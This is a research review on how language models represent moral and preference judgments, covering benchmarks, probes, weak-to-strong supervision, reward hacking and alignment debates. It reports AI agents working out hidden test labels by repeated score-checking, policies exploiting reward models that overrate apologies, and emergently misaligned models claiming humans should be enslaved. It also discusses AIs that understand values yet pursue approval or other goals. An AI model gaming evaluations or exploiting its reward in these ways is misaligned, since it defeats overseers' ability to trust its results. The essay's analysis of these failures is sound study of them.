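A typical commonsense item in ETHICS describes someone feeding a neighbour's dog expired meat, and the model judges whether this was clearly wrong. In one of the utilitarian items, the model judges whether one afternoon of hide-and-seek with a younger brother is "more pleasant" than another. In the first he giggles every time he is caught, and in the second the game tires him out enough to nap without whining. Neither afternoon is wrong, so the judgment is about which experience people prefer. The utilitarian items are the closest that ETHICS comes to ordinary preference data.

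For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy falls from 94 per cent on duty and justice to 82 per cent on pleasantness and 68 per cent on Alpaca. We would expect this order if the model represents right and wrong more sharply than likes and dislikes.

The form of the tasks probably explains some of the drop. The utilitarian and Alpaca items both involve comparing two texts, whereas the other moral items involve judging only one. The utilitarian prompt is also muddled, because its question is about which statement is "more useful" but the claim that follows is about which is more pleasant. A nap is arguably more useful than a giggle, so the prompt may have led ICM to the wrong concept.

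Stronger models don't seem to do especially badly on such questions. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) compared five models, including Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, with the majority of human annotators in the same moral domains. On average, the models matched the majority on 88 per cent of utility cases, 92 per cent of commonsense morality cases and 80 per cent of justice cases. The small base models' low utilitarian scores may therefore be due more to those models, or to ICM, than to the concept of pleasantness.

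The ICM researchers also tested for social bias, with 38 statements of human rights applied to 213 groups of people. Base models gave the wrong answer in 12 per cent of cases, chat models in 10 per cent and ICM in 4 per cent. This test favours ICM because the 213 statements about each right are nearly identical and share one correct answer, which makes their labels easy to predict from each other. All the models did better when a statement said that people "should have" a right than when it said that they "have" it. The "have" wording is partly a factual claim, so a model that denies that people from North Korea have the right to leave their country may be describing the world correctly, but the test counts this as bias.

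### What selecting for agreement does to a score

ETHICS includes a scenario only if enough of the raters who checked it agreed, for example four out of five. Its longer commonsense cases come from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly, and include only posts with lopsided votes. This filtering makes sense for a benchmark, which needs correct answers, but it has a large effect on the scores.

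Suppose that 95 per cent of people agree about half of all moral cases, and 60 per cent agree about the other half. A predictor that always gives the majority's answer will match a randomly chosen rater 77.5 per cent of the time. If five raters then judge each case, and we keep only the cases where at least four agree, about 98 per cent of the easy cases survive but only 42 per cent of the hard ones. On the surviving cases, the same predictor matches the agreed answer 94 per cent of the time. It still makes mistakes because in a fifth of the surviving hard cases, the raters who agreed happened to hold the minority view. Filtering the cases raises the score by 16 points, even though neither the predictor nor people's beliefs have changed.

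The Norm Bank isn't an independent check, because its builders took part of it from ETHICS. A fair comparison needs moral and non-moral judgments that have passed the same filter. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) come close in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They wrote pairs of short phrases in which one version is better than the other by the standard of morality, prudence, manners, taste or quality of evidence. Other pairs described things that were simply better or worse. Five annotators rated the pairs without knowing what the study was about, and a pair stayed in only if at least four chose the intended version as better.

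Liga and colleagues then had 14 base and instruction-tuned models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, continue each phrase after the word "is". They measured how strongly a model favours the better version:

gap = S(better) − S(worse), where S = P(approving words) − P(disapproving words)

P is the total probability the model gives to 14 words such as "right" and "good", or to 14 words such as "wrong" and "bad". The table shows the median gap across the 14 models.

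| Kind of pair | Example | After "is" | After "is morally" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting or mocking a crying child | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Other standards | Trimming or hacking the hedges of a historic mansion | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Descriptive | A harvest after steady rain or severe drought | 0.64 | 0.37 |

Without the word "morally", the models separate good from bad conduct barely more sharply than good from bad gardening. This is the best evidence so far against the idea that moral judgment is special, and it suggests that agreement among raters accounts for much of the apparent crispness. It doesn't show that ordinary preference is equally crisp, because nearly everyone prefers trimmed hedges, while people disagree about other preferences, such as whether a recipe should start with the history of the dish.

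### Cases on which people disagree

The other way to make the comparison fair is to test models on moral questions that divide people. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) did this with detailed dilemmas from real life. Models agreed with people where there was a strong consensus. Where people disagreed more, models tended towards the majority opinion instead of reproducing the range of human judgments. Prompting them to consider more values narrowed the gap substantially, so at least some of the missing opinions were available to the models. Failing to reproduce the range of opinions is different from failing to identify the majority opinion, which is what a preference probe has to predict.

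*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models' verdicts on 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole changed when the posts were rewritten without altering the underlying conflict. Superficial edits changed 7.5 per cent of the verdicts, which is within the 4 to 13 per cent that change when models are given the same post again. Changing the point of view changed 24.3 per cent. Some of these changes could be justified, since a reader might reasonably trust a first-person account less than a neutral one. Still, verdicts that depend on who tells the story are less stable than the benchmark scores imply.

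*From Stability to Inconsistency* (Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,079 dilemmas, each with six possible actions that represented different moral concerns. The models' choices changed with the number of options. GPT-4o rarely chose the action based on sanctity (purity or sacredness) from several, but often approved of it when it was the only option. These answers can be consistent, because a person can find an action acceptable and still prefer another. Llama 3 70B's answers are harder to reconcile, because it often chose the action based on authority from several but rejected it when it was the only option.

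Models can also reach the same verdict as people on different grounds. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* had people and models select the principles behind their judgments, and measured overlap as the number of principles both selected divided by the number either selected. If each selects two and they share one, the overlap is a third. For questions of duty, the average overlap was only 0.235, although the models' verdicts matched the human majority on 74 to 94 per cent of those cases. A model could therefore agree with people on most verdicts while relying on a proxy for moral judgment, at least if the principles it selects are related to how it reached its verdicts.

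Most of these results come from assistant models, which post-training may have pushed towards a single cautious opinion. None of the results shows how well ICM would do on a base model with the cases excluded from ETHICS.

Contamination is another reason for caution. ETHICS has been public since 2020, years before the four models that ICM used to label it were trained, and some of its scenarios come from forum threads whose comments contain the verdicts. Jotautaitė and colleagues wrote new dilemmas partly because the standard moral surveys may be in models' training data. The base models' modest accuracy when prompted directly, 65 to 67 per cent on commonsense morality, counts against simple memorisation. But a search for coherent labels could also recover labels that a model has only weakly memorised. Since a 7-billion-parameter model reaches 96 per cent and a Llama model of about the same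 size reaches 86, a test on scenarios written after the models' training would be useful.

### Recognising a moral question and answering it

A model can represent that a text concerns morality without representing whether the conduct it describes is right or wrong. A perfect detector of moral content would give a high score both to donating a kidney to a stranger and to selling fake cancer drugs. Much of the evidence from activations concerns this kind of detection.

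In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied base models from the OLMo family using moral foundations theory, which holds that people's moral judgments draw on several distinct concerns, called foundations. For each of six foundations (care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity), Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe to tell moral sentences from neutral ones on a similar topic. The average cosine similarity between the probes' directions was about 0.26, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. The average for six non-moral concepts, such as tense and sentiment, was 0.013, which suggests that the moral directions are distinct but have something in common.

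These results rest on small samples. Each probe learned 2,049 numbers from 32 pairs and was tested on 16 sentences. A perfect score on 16 sentences is compatible with a true accuracy of 79 per cent. The comparison with an independent set of 30 published scenarios also offers limited reassurance. Directions for the same foundation had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21 across the two datasets, while directions for different foundations within the original dataset averaged 0.41 by the same method. Some of this gap arises because five scenarios per foundation give noisy directions. But what the original dataset's directions have in common may partly reflect how someone wrote the sentences. It may also reflect emotion, since moral sentences tend to be emotional and the experiment did not control for that.

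Another result in the same paper bears more directly on salience. When Reblitz-Richardson grouped the activations for moral sentences without using labels, the groups barely matched the six foundations. The best agreement was 0.03, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. So the foundations don't stand out in the activations, even though they are easy to decode with labels.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) tested directions from larger models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on Reddit posts that people had labelled by moral foundation. Every direction in all seven base models separated the posts to some extent, so the separation doesn't depend on post-training. But it was only 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, even at the best layer for each direction. If the scores form bell curves of equal width, that is an AUROC of about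 0.55 to 0.69, where 0.5 is guessing, far below the near-perfect scores on constructed sentences. Post-training had mixed effects, strengthening the care direction in Llama 3.1 8B but weakening all five directions in Qwen2.5 7B.

Yu and colleagues also showed that the directions affect behaviour. Adding a direction to a model's activations raised the model's score for the corresponding foundation on a questionnaire about moral values, and subtracting it lowered the score. The change was close to proportional to the amount added or subtracted in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. The models therefore use these directions, or something close to them, when they express how much they value care or loyalty, which is different from judging a particular act.

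Liga and colleagues found that features that detect a word can easily be mistaken for features that represent morality. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that were active on moral prompts but not on neutral ones. Most of these features responded to the word "morally". They were almost as active on prompts about a harvest after steady rain as on prompts about moral conduct, as long as the prompt ended in "is morally", and they were nearly inactive on moral conduct when that word was missing.

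When Liga and colleagues asked the models which of the five standards each pair involved, the models' top choice agreed with the annotators on 81 to 92 per cent of the prompts, where guessing would give 20 per cent. Recognizing the standard has only a small influence on which version the models prefer. In the eight models tested, removing the direction associated with moral words typically weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair by a few per cent.

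### One axis for different kinds of good

If the verdict doesn't depend much on a specifically moral concept, it must come from something more general. Liga and colleagues looked for it in attention heads, the components of a language model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. In each model they selected the ten heads that seemed most specific to moral prompts. On new pairs, these heads contributed just as much to judgments of prudence, manners, taste and evidence as to moral judgments. Their share of the effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on the other pairs, averaged 1.00 with the word "morally" and 0.90 without it. On 400 ETHICS scenarios, which the researchers hadn't written, disabling the heads removed 37 to 39 per cent of the difference between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, compared with 1 to 3 per cent for ten random heads.

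The activations support the same conclusion. The direction from worse to better conduct in moral pairs had a cosine of 0.72 to 0.94 with the corresponding direction in non-moral pairs. Adding the non-moral direction made all 14 models judge moral conduct more favourably too. Without the word "morally", the heads contributed as much when a phrase described someone winning or losing a raffle as when it described conduct.

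A model that represents different kinds of good on a shared axis can confuse them. In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) had models rate the morality and the grammar of 68 sentences in which the two were unrelated. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 0.05 for people. On a grammar scale from −10 to 10, the model gave −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop and 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water.

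The same model's moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's and hardly at all with grammar, whereas its grammar ratings correlated with both morality and grammar. This is some evidence that moral judgment is represented crisply, though the sentences ranged from extreme virtue to extreme vice, which left little room for disagreement. When Cho and colleagues reversed the moral direction in the activations, ratings of grammar improved, as did ratings of how much an object in the background of the sentence was worth. Base and tuned models had the same overlap between morality and grammar in their activations, which Cho and colleagues suspect comes from the many uses of words such as "good" in ordinary text. The larger closed models kept morality and grammar separate in their ratings, so a capable model can apparently correct for the overlap even if it is still there.

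None of these experiments includes the helpfulness of a reply. The case for adding it to the axis rests on other results. Maiya and colleagues found one direction for both writing quality and common sense, and Ying and colleagues found that probes for factual truth also sort ethical statements. If helpfulness belongs on the axis too, then when a model is asked which reply is "more helpful and harmless", its answer may partly reflect which one is morally better. That would be a fair guide to helpfulness for most requests, but it would fail when someone wants help with a scam, because the more helpful reply is morally worse. It also wouldn't help choose between two morally acceptable answers about a dripping tap.

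### Emergent misalignment

Some researchers see further evidence for a shared axis in emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow bad behavior also behaves badly on unrelated subjects. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then made claims unrelated to code, such as that humans should be enslaved. The effect also appears in base models that receive the same training.

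Cho and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour spreads because different kinds of it are already close together in the model before fine-tuning. They have not tested this, but two other studies fit it. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a pretrained model's activations on particular questions to predict how badly it would answer them after narrow training. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied how much of the pretraining data showed the unwanted behaviour in an artificial setting. On a hard task, raising the share from about a third to all of the data nearly doubled the behaviour's later spread relative to how strongly the model had learned it.

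Both results show that pretraining influences the spread, but not that the spread follows an axis from good to bad. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, offer a simpler account, in which harmful behavior spreads to questions that resemble the training examples, whether or not the model has a concept of badness. They measured how close each test question was to the harmful training examples in the base model's activations. The fine-tuned model tended to give worse answers to closer questions, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. They also found no general direction for misalignment that carried over from one fine-tuned model to another.

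The effect is also less common than one would expect if the axis were universal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, mostly in those with over 200 billion parameters, and stopping the training earlier usually prevented it. Yet Liga and colleagues found the shared direction in every model they tested, down to 1 billion parameters. A model can evidently have the axis and still learn to write insecure code without moving along it.

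Changing the pretraining data about AI doesn't seem to break the connection either. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models with different pretraining mixtures, some designed to encourage good behaviour. All four became misaligned after each of three kinds of narrow training. Perhaps the association between different kinds of bad behaviour comes from human writing in general, which no such mixture would remove. Or perhaps fine-tuning creates it, in which case emergent misalignment is weak evidence about what base models represent.

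## What follows for training and oversight without good labels

A base model's concept of preference is useful to developers only if they can train the model to use that concept rather than a different one. This is fairly easy with plenty of accurate labels, because they rule out most of the alternatives. People disagree about what happens when labels are scarce, or are wrong on tasks that are too hard for the labelers. Optimists think such labels can still work, since they only have to indicate a concept the model already has. Pessimists expect the model to learn whatever fits the labels best, including their mistakes.

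### Weak supervisors and strong students

In 2023, researchers had no model so far ahead of people that they could study this directly. Burns and colleagues, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used an analogy instead. A small model took the place of the human supervisors, and a large one took the place of an AI whose work they can't reliably judge. The experiment had three steps:

1. They fine-tuned the small model on gold labels and had it label new examples. These weak labels contained all of the small model's mistakes.
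2. They fine-tuned a large base model, the student, on the weak labels.
3. They fine-tuned a second copy of the large model on gold labels, to estimate the highest accuracy the student could have reached (the ceiling).

They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time and the ceiling is 80 per cent, a student that scores 70 per cent has recovered half of the gap, so its PGR is 50 per cent. A student that scores 62 per cent has a PGR of 10 per cent.

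Language tasks were closer to the first case and preference to the second. On 22 language benchmarks, the PGR was above 20 per cent even when the student was far larger than its supervisor, and it was often above 50 per cent for the largest students. On the comparisons for ChatGPT's reward model, the PGR was usually about 10 per cent and almost never above 20.

Disagreement among raters doesn't easily explain the difference. As with CCS on Alpaca, random errors in the test labels would shrink the student's gain and the whole gap in the same proportion, leaving the PGR unchanged. Perhaps preference was less salient in these models than the concepts in the language tasks. The language results may also be inflated. Burns and colleagues point out that the pretraining data probably contained questions much like those in the benchmarks, which would make the right answers unusually easy to elicit.

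They then tried to make preference more salient without labels. Before training on the weak labels, the student learned to predict the text of all the replies in the comparison data, with no indication of which ones raters had preferred. The idea came from an earlier finding that a model trained only to predict online reviews comes to represent sentiment prominently. The extra step raised the PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even though the ceiling model received it too. Also stopping the training when accuracy peaked raised the PGR to between 30 and 40 per cent, but finding that peak requires gold labels.

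This is some of the best evidence that developers can make preference more salient with little effort. It isn't conclusive, because people or stronger models may have written some of the replies, so the student could have learned about good replies from the replies themselves.

Burns and colleagues also warn that their analogy may be too optimistic. In their experiments, larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller students did, but pretraining had never required the students to predict the mistakes of a small neural network. Pretraining does require a base model to predict what people write, including when they are wrong. A student with human supervisors could therefore imitate their errors much more easily, which is the human simulator problem again.

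### Newer methods and unfamiliar data

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents look for better ways to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. The supervisor was a chat model with half a billion parameters, the student was a 4-billion-parameter base model, and the task was to predict people's preferences between chat replies. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23 per cent of the performance gap between the supervisor and a student trained on correct labels. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days and recovered 97 per cent.

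One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 93 per cent, closely resembles the optimists' picture. It starts with CCS and uses the majority of the weak labels to decide which of CCS's two groups is the right one. The student then trains mainly on examples where CCS and the weak label agree, and a last stage rewards it for giving the same verdict when the two replies swap places. So the weak labels help identify a direction in the base model's activations, and that direction helps filter out the labels' mistakes.

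But the 97 per cent overstates what someone without gold labels could achieve. The agents could score their predictions against the gold labels without limit, which let them choose methods and random seeds by test score. They also worked out some of the hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen, Qiu and colleagues therefore tried two of the methods on new tasks. According to the announcement quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2026), the better one reached 94 per cent on mathematics and 47 per cent on coding, which was still double the human result.

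Another method failed to carry over to production scale. It had a PGR of 78 per cent in the small experiment, but with Claude Sonnet 4 and a production dataset of helpfulness preferences it raised accuracy by only half a point, which is within the noise. The method corrects weak labels by comparing them with the base model's own choices between replies A and B, and those choices were only slightly better than chance. Wen, Qiu and colleagues suspect that they elicited the model's judgment badly, because they had it answer with one letter without reasoning first. Either way, they could not easily find a concept strong enough to correct people's labels in a much larger model.

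A student can also do well on familiar data without finding a general concept. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on weak labels for one preference dataset and tested them on others of the same broad kind. The table shows the students' gains over their supervisors, in percentage points, first with weak labels alone and then with a remedy the researchers call anchoring.

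| Student | Trained on | Tested on | Weak labels alone | With anchoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | UltraFeedback | Anthropic Helpful | 0.6 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | 1.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 | −3.1 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | 0.0 | −2.6 |

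In the first row, the student trained only on weak labels recovered 73 per cent of the gap on UltraFeedback but was hardly better than its supervisor on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons.

Anchoring rests on the guess that a model already has broadly useful representations of good replies, and that training on one dataset distorts them. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model and penalises the student for drifting away from it:

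loss = weak-label loss + λ · (mean squared difference between the two models' activations)

The difference covers only the words of the replies, usually at the last layer, and λ sets the penalty's strength. Of three strengths tested on one dataset, the weakest worked best, so a slight pull towards the original seems to be enough. Anchoring was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, but it sometimes made results worse, as the last row shows.

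Both students were already post-trained, so the representations worth preserving may come partly from earlier training on preferences. Better use of weak labels can also solve only a small part of the problem. On unfamiliar datasets, students trained on weak labels alone were on average 6.4 points below the ceiling. By Le and colleagues' figures, about 5.2 of those points would have remained with gold labels from the original dataset. The datasets differ in their requests, replies and raters, so it isn't clear whether the remaining gap reflects different preferences or different proxy features.

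Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, offer a theory of why weak labels can work at all. In their model, a reply is a list of d numbers, x, and its reward is a sum of parts:

r(x) = r₁(θ₁·x) + r₂(θ₂·x) + … + r_K(θ_K·x)

Each θ is a direction that matters for one task. Pretraining narrows each direction down to a small region of s dimensions, but not to the direction itself. Awano and Suzuki prove that the number of weakly labelled examples needed to find it grows as s^(3/2), regardless of the total number of dimensions, d. If d is 4,096 and s is 64, that is 512 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Without the narrowing from pretraining, the known lower limit is about 4,096 examples.

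This is a precise version of the claim that labels only have to point to a concept the model already has. But the theorem assumes that the weak model's direction is already almost exactly right, and its remaining error limits how accurate the student can become. The theorem therefore explains why a few labels might be enough, but not how a student could overcome systematically wrong supervisors. The proof also covers only two-layer networks, and the experiments use synthetic data.

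### A few hundred labels, or a written principle

Developers can ask people for a small number of labels and use the model to label more data. Galatolo and Beloucif did this for one group of PRISM raters and also tested it on the standard datasets. In those tests, they trained a probe on 500 labelled pairs, used it to label up to 50,000 more, and then trained the model on the newly labelled pairs with a common method such as DPO.

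The table shows how Qwen 3 14B did on HH-RLHF after training on the probe's labels, compared with the same model trained directly on different numbers of the original human labels. An AI judge compared their replies, and ties make up the rest of each row.

| Human labels for the other model | Probe-labelled model won (%) | Other model won (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 47.0 | 28.6 |
| 1,000 | 47.4 | 41.4 |
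| 2,500 | 35.4 | 56.4 |
| 5,000 | 36.2 | 57.4 |
| 50,000 | 31.6 | 65.6 |

With the probe, 500 labels were therefore as useful as between 1,000 and 2,500 without it, and Galatolo and Beloucif report the same range for smaller models. This saving is useful, and it is surprising because the probe disagrees with the raters on about two pairs in five.

The paper makes the larger claim that the method can compete with 50 to 100 times as many labels. Its best results come from a different training method, IPO. Under IPO, the probe's labels often did as well as the 50,000 originals. But on Nectar and UltraFeedback, models trained with IPO on the probe's labels lost to those trained on random labels in all ten comparisons. If random labels do that well, matching the original labels is not evidence that the probe's labels are good. With DPO, the probe's labels beat random ones in 13 of 15 comparisons,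 mostly by modest margins. A small evaluation by four people, on 250 pairs of replies, was consistent with the general pattern.

The 500 labels still have to come from the people whose preferences matter. People also need to check what the probe has learned, because it will copy any bias in those labels into all 50,000. If the raters favoured longer replies, for example, the probe might do little more than measure length. Testing it on a second set of labelled pairs, in which the longer reply is worse, would reveal this.

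Labels from a small model can also be better training data than labels from people. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) tested this on four question-and-answer forums. It reports that larger models trained on human labels beat a baseline 53.9 per cent of the time, while those trained on labels from a small model beat it 55.8 per cent of the time. The small model had learned from 30 per cent of the human data. Giving more weight to its confident labels raised the figure to 56.6 per cent. Perhaps the small model learned what the raters had in common and missed their individual quirks. However, these differences are small, and another preference model did the scoring.

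The alternative is to describe the concept in words, for example in a constitution, which is a written set of principles for an AI to follow. Wen and colleagues propose repeating the procedure they used to build their Claude 4 Sonnet assistant for each principle, with ICM labelling which of two replies follows it better. A full constitution would be a harder test than the one-line description used for that assistant, because a constitution's principles can conflict.

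People would write the principles and check how the model interprets them. The model might, for example, take "Be supportive" to mean telling Nina that she was right to lie to her friend. Wen and colleagues suggest that other models could criticise the replies to help people notice problems they would otherwise miss.

Researchers can ask people to check the labels the model is least confident in, as Mahbub and colleagues did for Nigeria. For all three of the groups with the lowest accuracy, this made the results more accurate but the labels less coherent. A high coherence score therefore can't replace the human check, because a model's mistaken labels for a group can be more coherent than more accurate ones. This procedure also wouldn't catch mistakes that the model makes confidently.

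### Optimising against an elicited reward model

So far, success has mostly meant ranking a given pair of replies correctly. In reinforcement learning, the model in training (the policy) produces new replies and moves towards whatever the reward model scores highly, so mistakes that the reward model rarely made on the given pairs can become common.

Suppose a reward model scores grovelling apologies at 5 when it should score them at 0, and scores every other reply at about 0. If one reply in 1,000 is such an apology, only 0.2 per cent of random pairs contain one, so the mistake hardly affects accuracy on ordinary pairs. But by the formula that Shapira and colleagues used for flattery, training at a strength (β) of 1 raises the share of apologies from 0.1 to 13 per cent, and a strength of 2 raises it to 96 per cent.

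*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. The policy exploited this until training collapsed. *CriticHack* (2026) reports a related problem in a reward model that judges robots from images. Its good average accuracy hid failures on the cases that optimisation made more common.

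In the best-known experiments on this, Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared the score from the reward model used in training with the score from a separate reference model as the policy moved further from its starting point (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, 2025). The first score can keep rising after the second has begun to fall. This happens both with reinforcement learning and when a model generates several replies and keeps the one with the highest score (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

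There is little evidence on whether elicited reward models are more or less vulnerable than ordinary ones. Burns and colleagues did not train a policy and listed this among their open questions. Le and colleagues tested only choosing the best of four replies. The assistant that Wen and colleagues trained with ICM showed no obvious problems, but they evaluated it only with another reward model.

A reward model that uses a general concept of helpfulness should, in principle, score unusual replies more accurately than one that has memorised the habits of particular raters. But if the labels, the reward model and the policy all come from the same base model, the policy may easily find replies that the reward model scores incorrectly.

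*PIRA* (2025) lists two common remedies. One is to keep the policy close to its starting point, which also limits how much it can improve. The other is to combine several reward models, which helps only if they make different mistakes. Christian's comparison of Llama and Gemma suggests that reward models built on the same base model will share some biases, which would make combining them less useful.

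A more direct remedy is to have people judge what the policy produces after training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that training is safer when the comparison data cover the replies the optimised policy is likely to produce. A few new labels would expose the fault at once in the apology case, but people may be unable to tell that anything is wrong with a million lines of code. Elicitation is meant for that situation, and the policy's activations might help there. In the apology case, the researchers used a plot to compare eight replies that exploited the reward model with eight normal ones, and concluded that activations could help to detect such exploitation. However, sixteen replies are very few, and someone had already identified the bad ones.

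### Representing values and pursuing them

An AI could represent human preferences accurately and still pursue something else, just as a con artist understands what the victim wants and uses that knowledge against them. How well a language model understands human values and how much that should reassure us are therefore separate questions.

*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), an essay by Matthew Barnett, set off a long debate about this. It addresses the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers have long argued that advanced AI will be extremely hard to align with human values. Barnett separates two problems. The first is to specify a function that people can use to judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. The second is to make an AI care about that function. He argues that MIRI used to treat both as hard, and that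 GPT-4 had largely solved the first, because anyone could ask it whether an outcome was good and get a sensible answer. The second problem remains, but on this view alignment as a whole is easier than MIRI had expected.

Barnett acknowledges that knowledge hidden inside a model would not be enough, since the model could give deceptive answers or none. People would also need to be able to obtain the model's judgments and use them in training, which is what elicitation research aims for.

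Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, replied that he had always expected a superintelligence to be able to predict "what a human will thumbs-up or thumbs-down". He considers it straightforward to get a concept into a model's predictions but hard to get it into the model's preferences, because evidence corrects mistaken beliefs and nothing similar corrects mistaken goals. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because it makes them a small target that training is unlikely to hit by luck.

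One commenter summarized Barnett's position as saying that human values are no longer such a small target, because a very short program can now point to them by asking GPT what is good. A critic answered that an instruction to phone a random stranger and ask them would be just as short, and nobody thinks that would solve alignment. Barnett's defenders called the comparison unfair, because a stranger would be too slow and know too little about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the AI making it.

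The defenders have a point about speed and context, but their answer doesn't address optimisation. A judge inside the system still has to withstand an AI that searches for plans the judge will approve. Being fast and well informed won't help if the judge has a bias like overrating apologies.

Another commenter applied the argument to training, saying that what matters is which of the goals that would do well in training is simplest for a model to adopt, given everything it already represents. If a model already has a salient concept of what people want, it needs little more to adopt that as a goal, which weakens the argument from complexity. But a concept of what people approve of may be just as salient, and it fits people's ratings better wherever they are mistaken.

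Some participants questioned whether the line between predicting and preferring is as sharp as Yudkowsky thinks. One asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. Gilg and colleagues later used a direction to control Gemma's choices. This supports the participants' doubts, but it is not very reassuring, because what the direction favoured depended on the character the model was playing. The commenter Vojta Kovarik was willing to grant that current models do care about people's preferences, but worried about whether powerful models would care robustly, without starting to maximise approval instead and without failing under much stronger optimisation.

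A related dispute is about how alien an AI's motives would be. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AIs built with current methods would have alien drives. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts this in his essay *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, partly because AI development now begins with a vast amount of human text. Starting from human text is a reason to expect AIs to have familiar concepts, but that text also contains many familiar bad motives.

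MIRI's side of the debate also objects that ordinary human values are the wrong thing to elicit. On this view, safer goals for a very powerful AI would be to accept correction from people (corrigibility) and to have little impact beyond its task. A model trained on human text won't have learned these goals, the argument goes, because they are not part of everyday life. One reply was that people do write about such goals, and that much of corrigibility amounts to continuing to do what certain people ask. Still, far more people have written about whether an answer was helpful than about whether a machine should let itself be switched off. If salience depends on how often a concept helps to predict text, corrigibility is probably harder to elicit than helpfulness.
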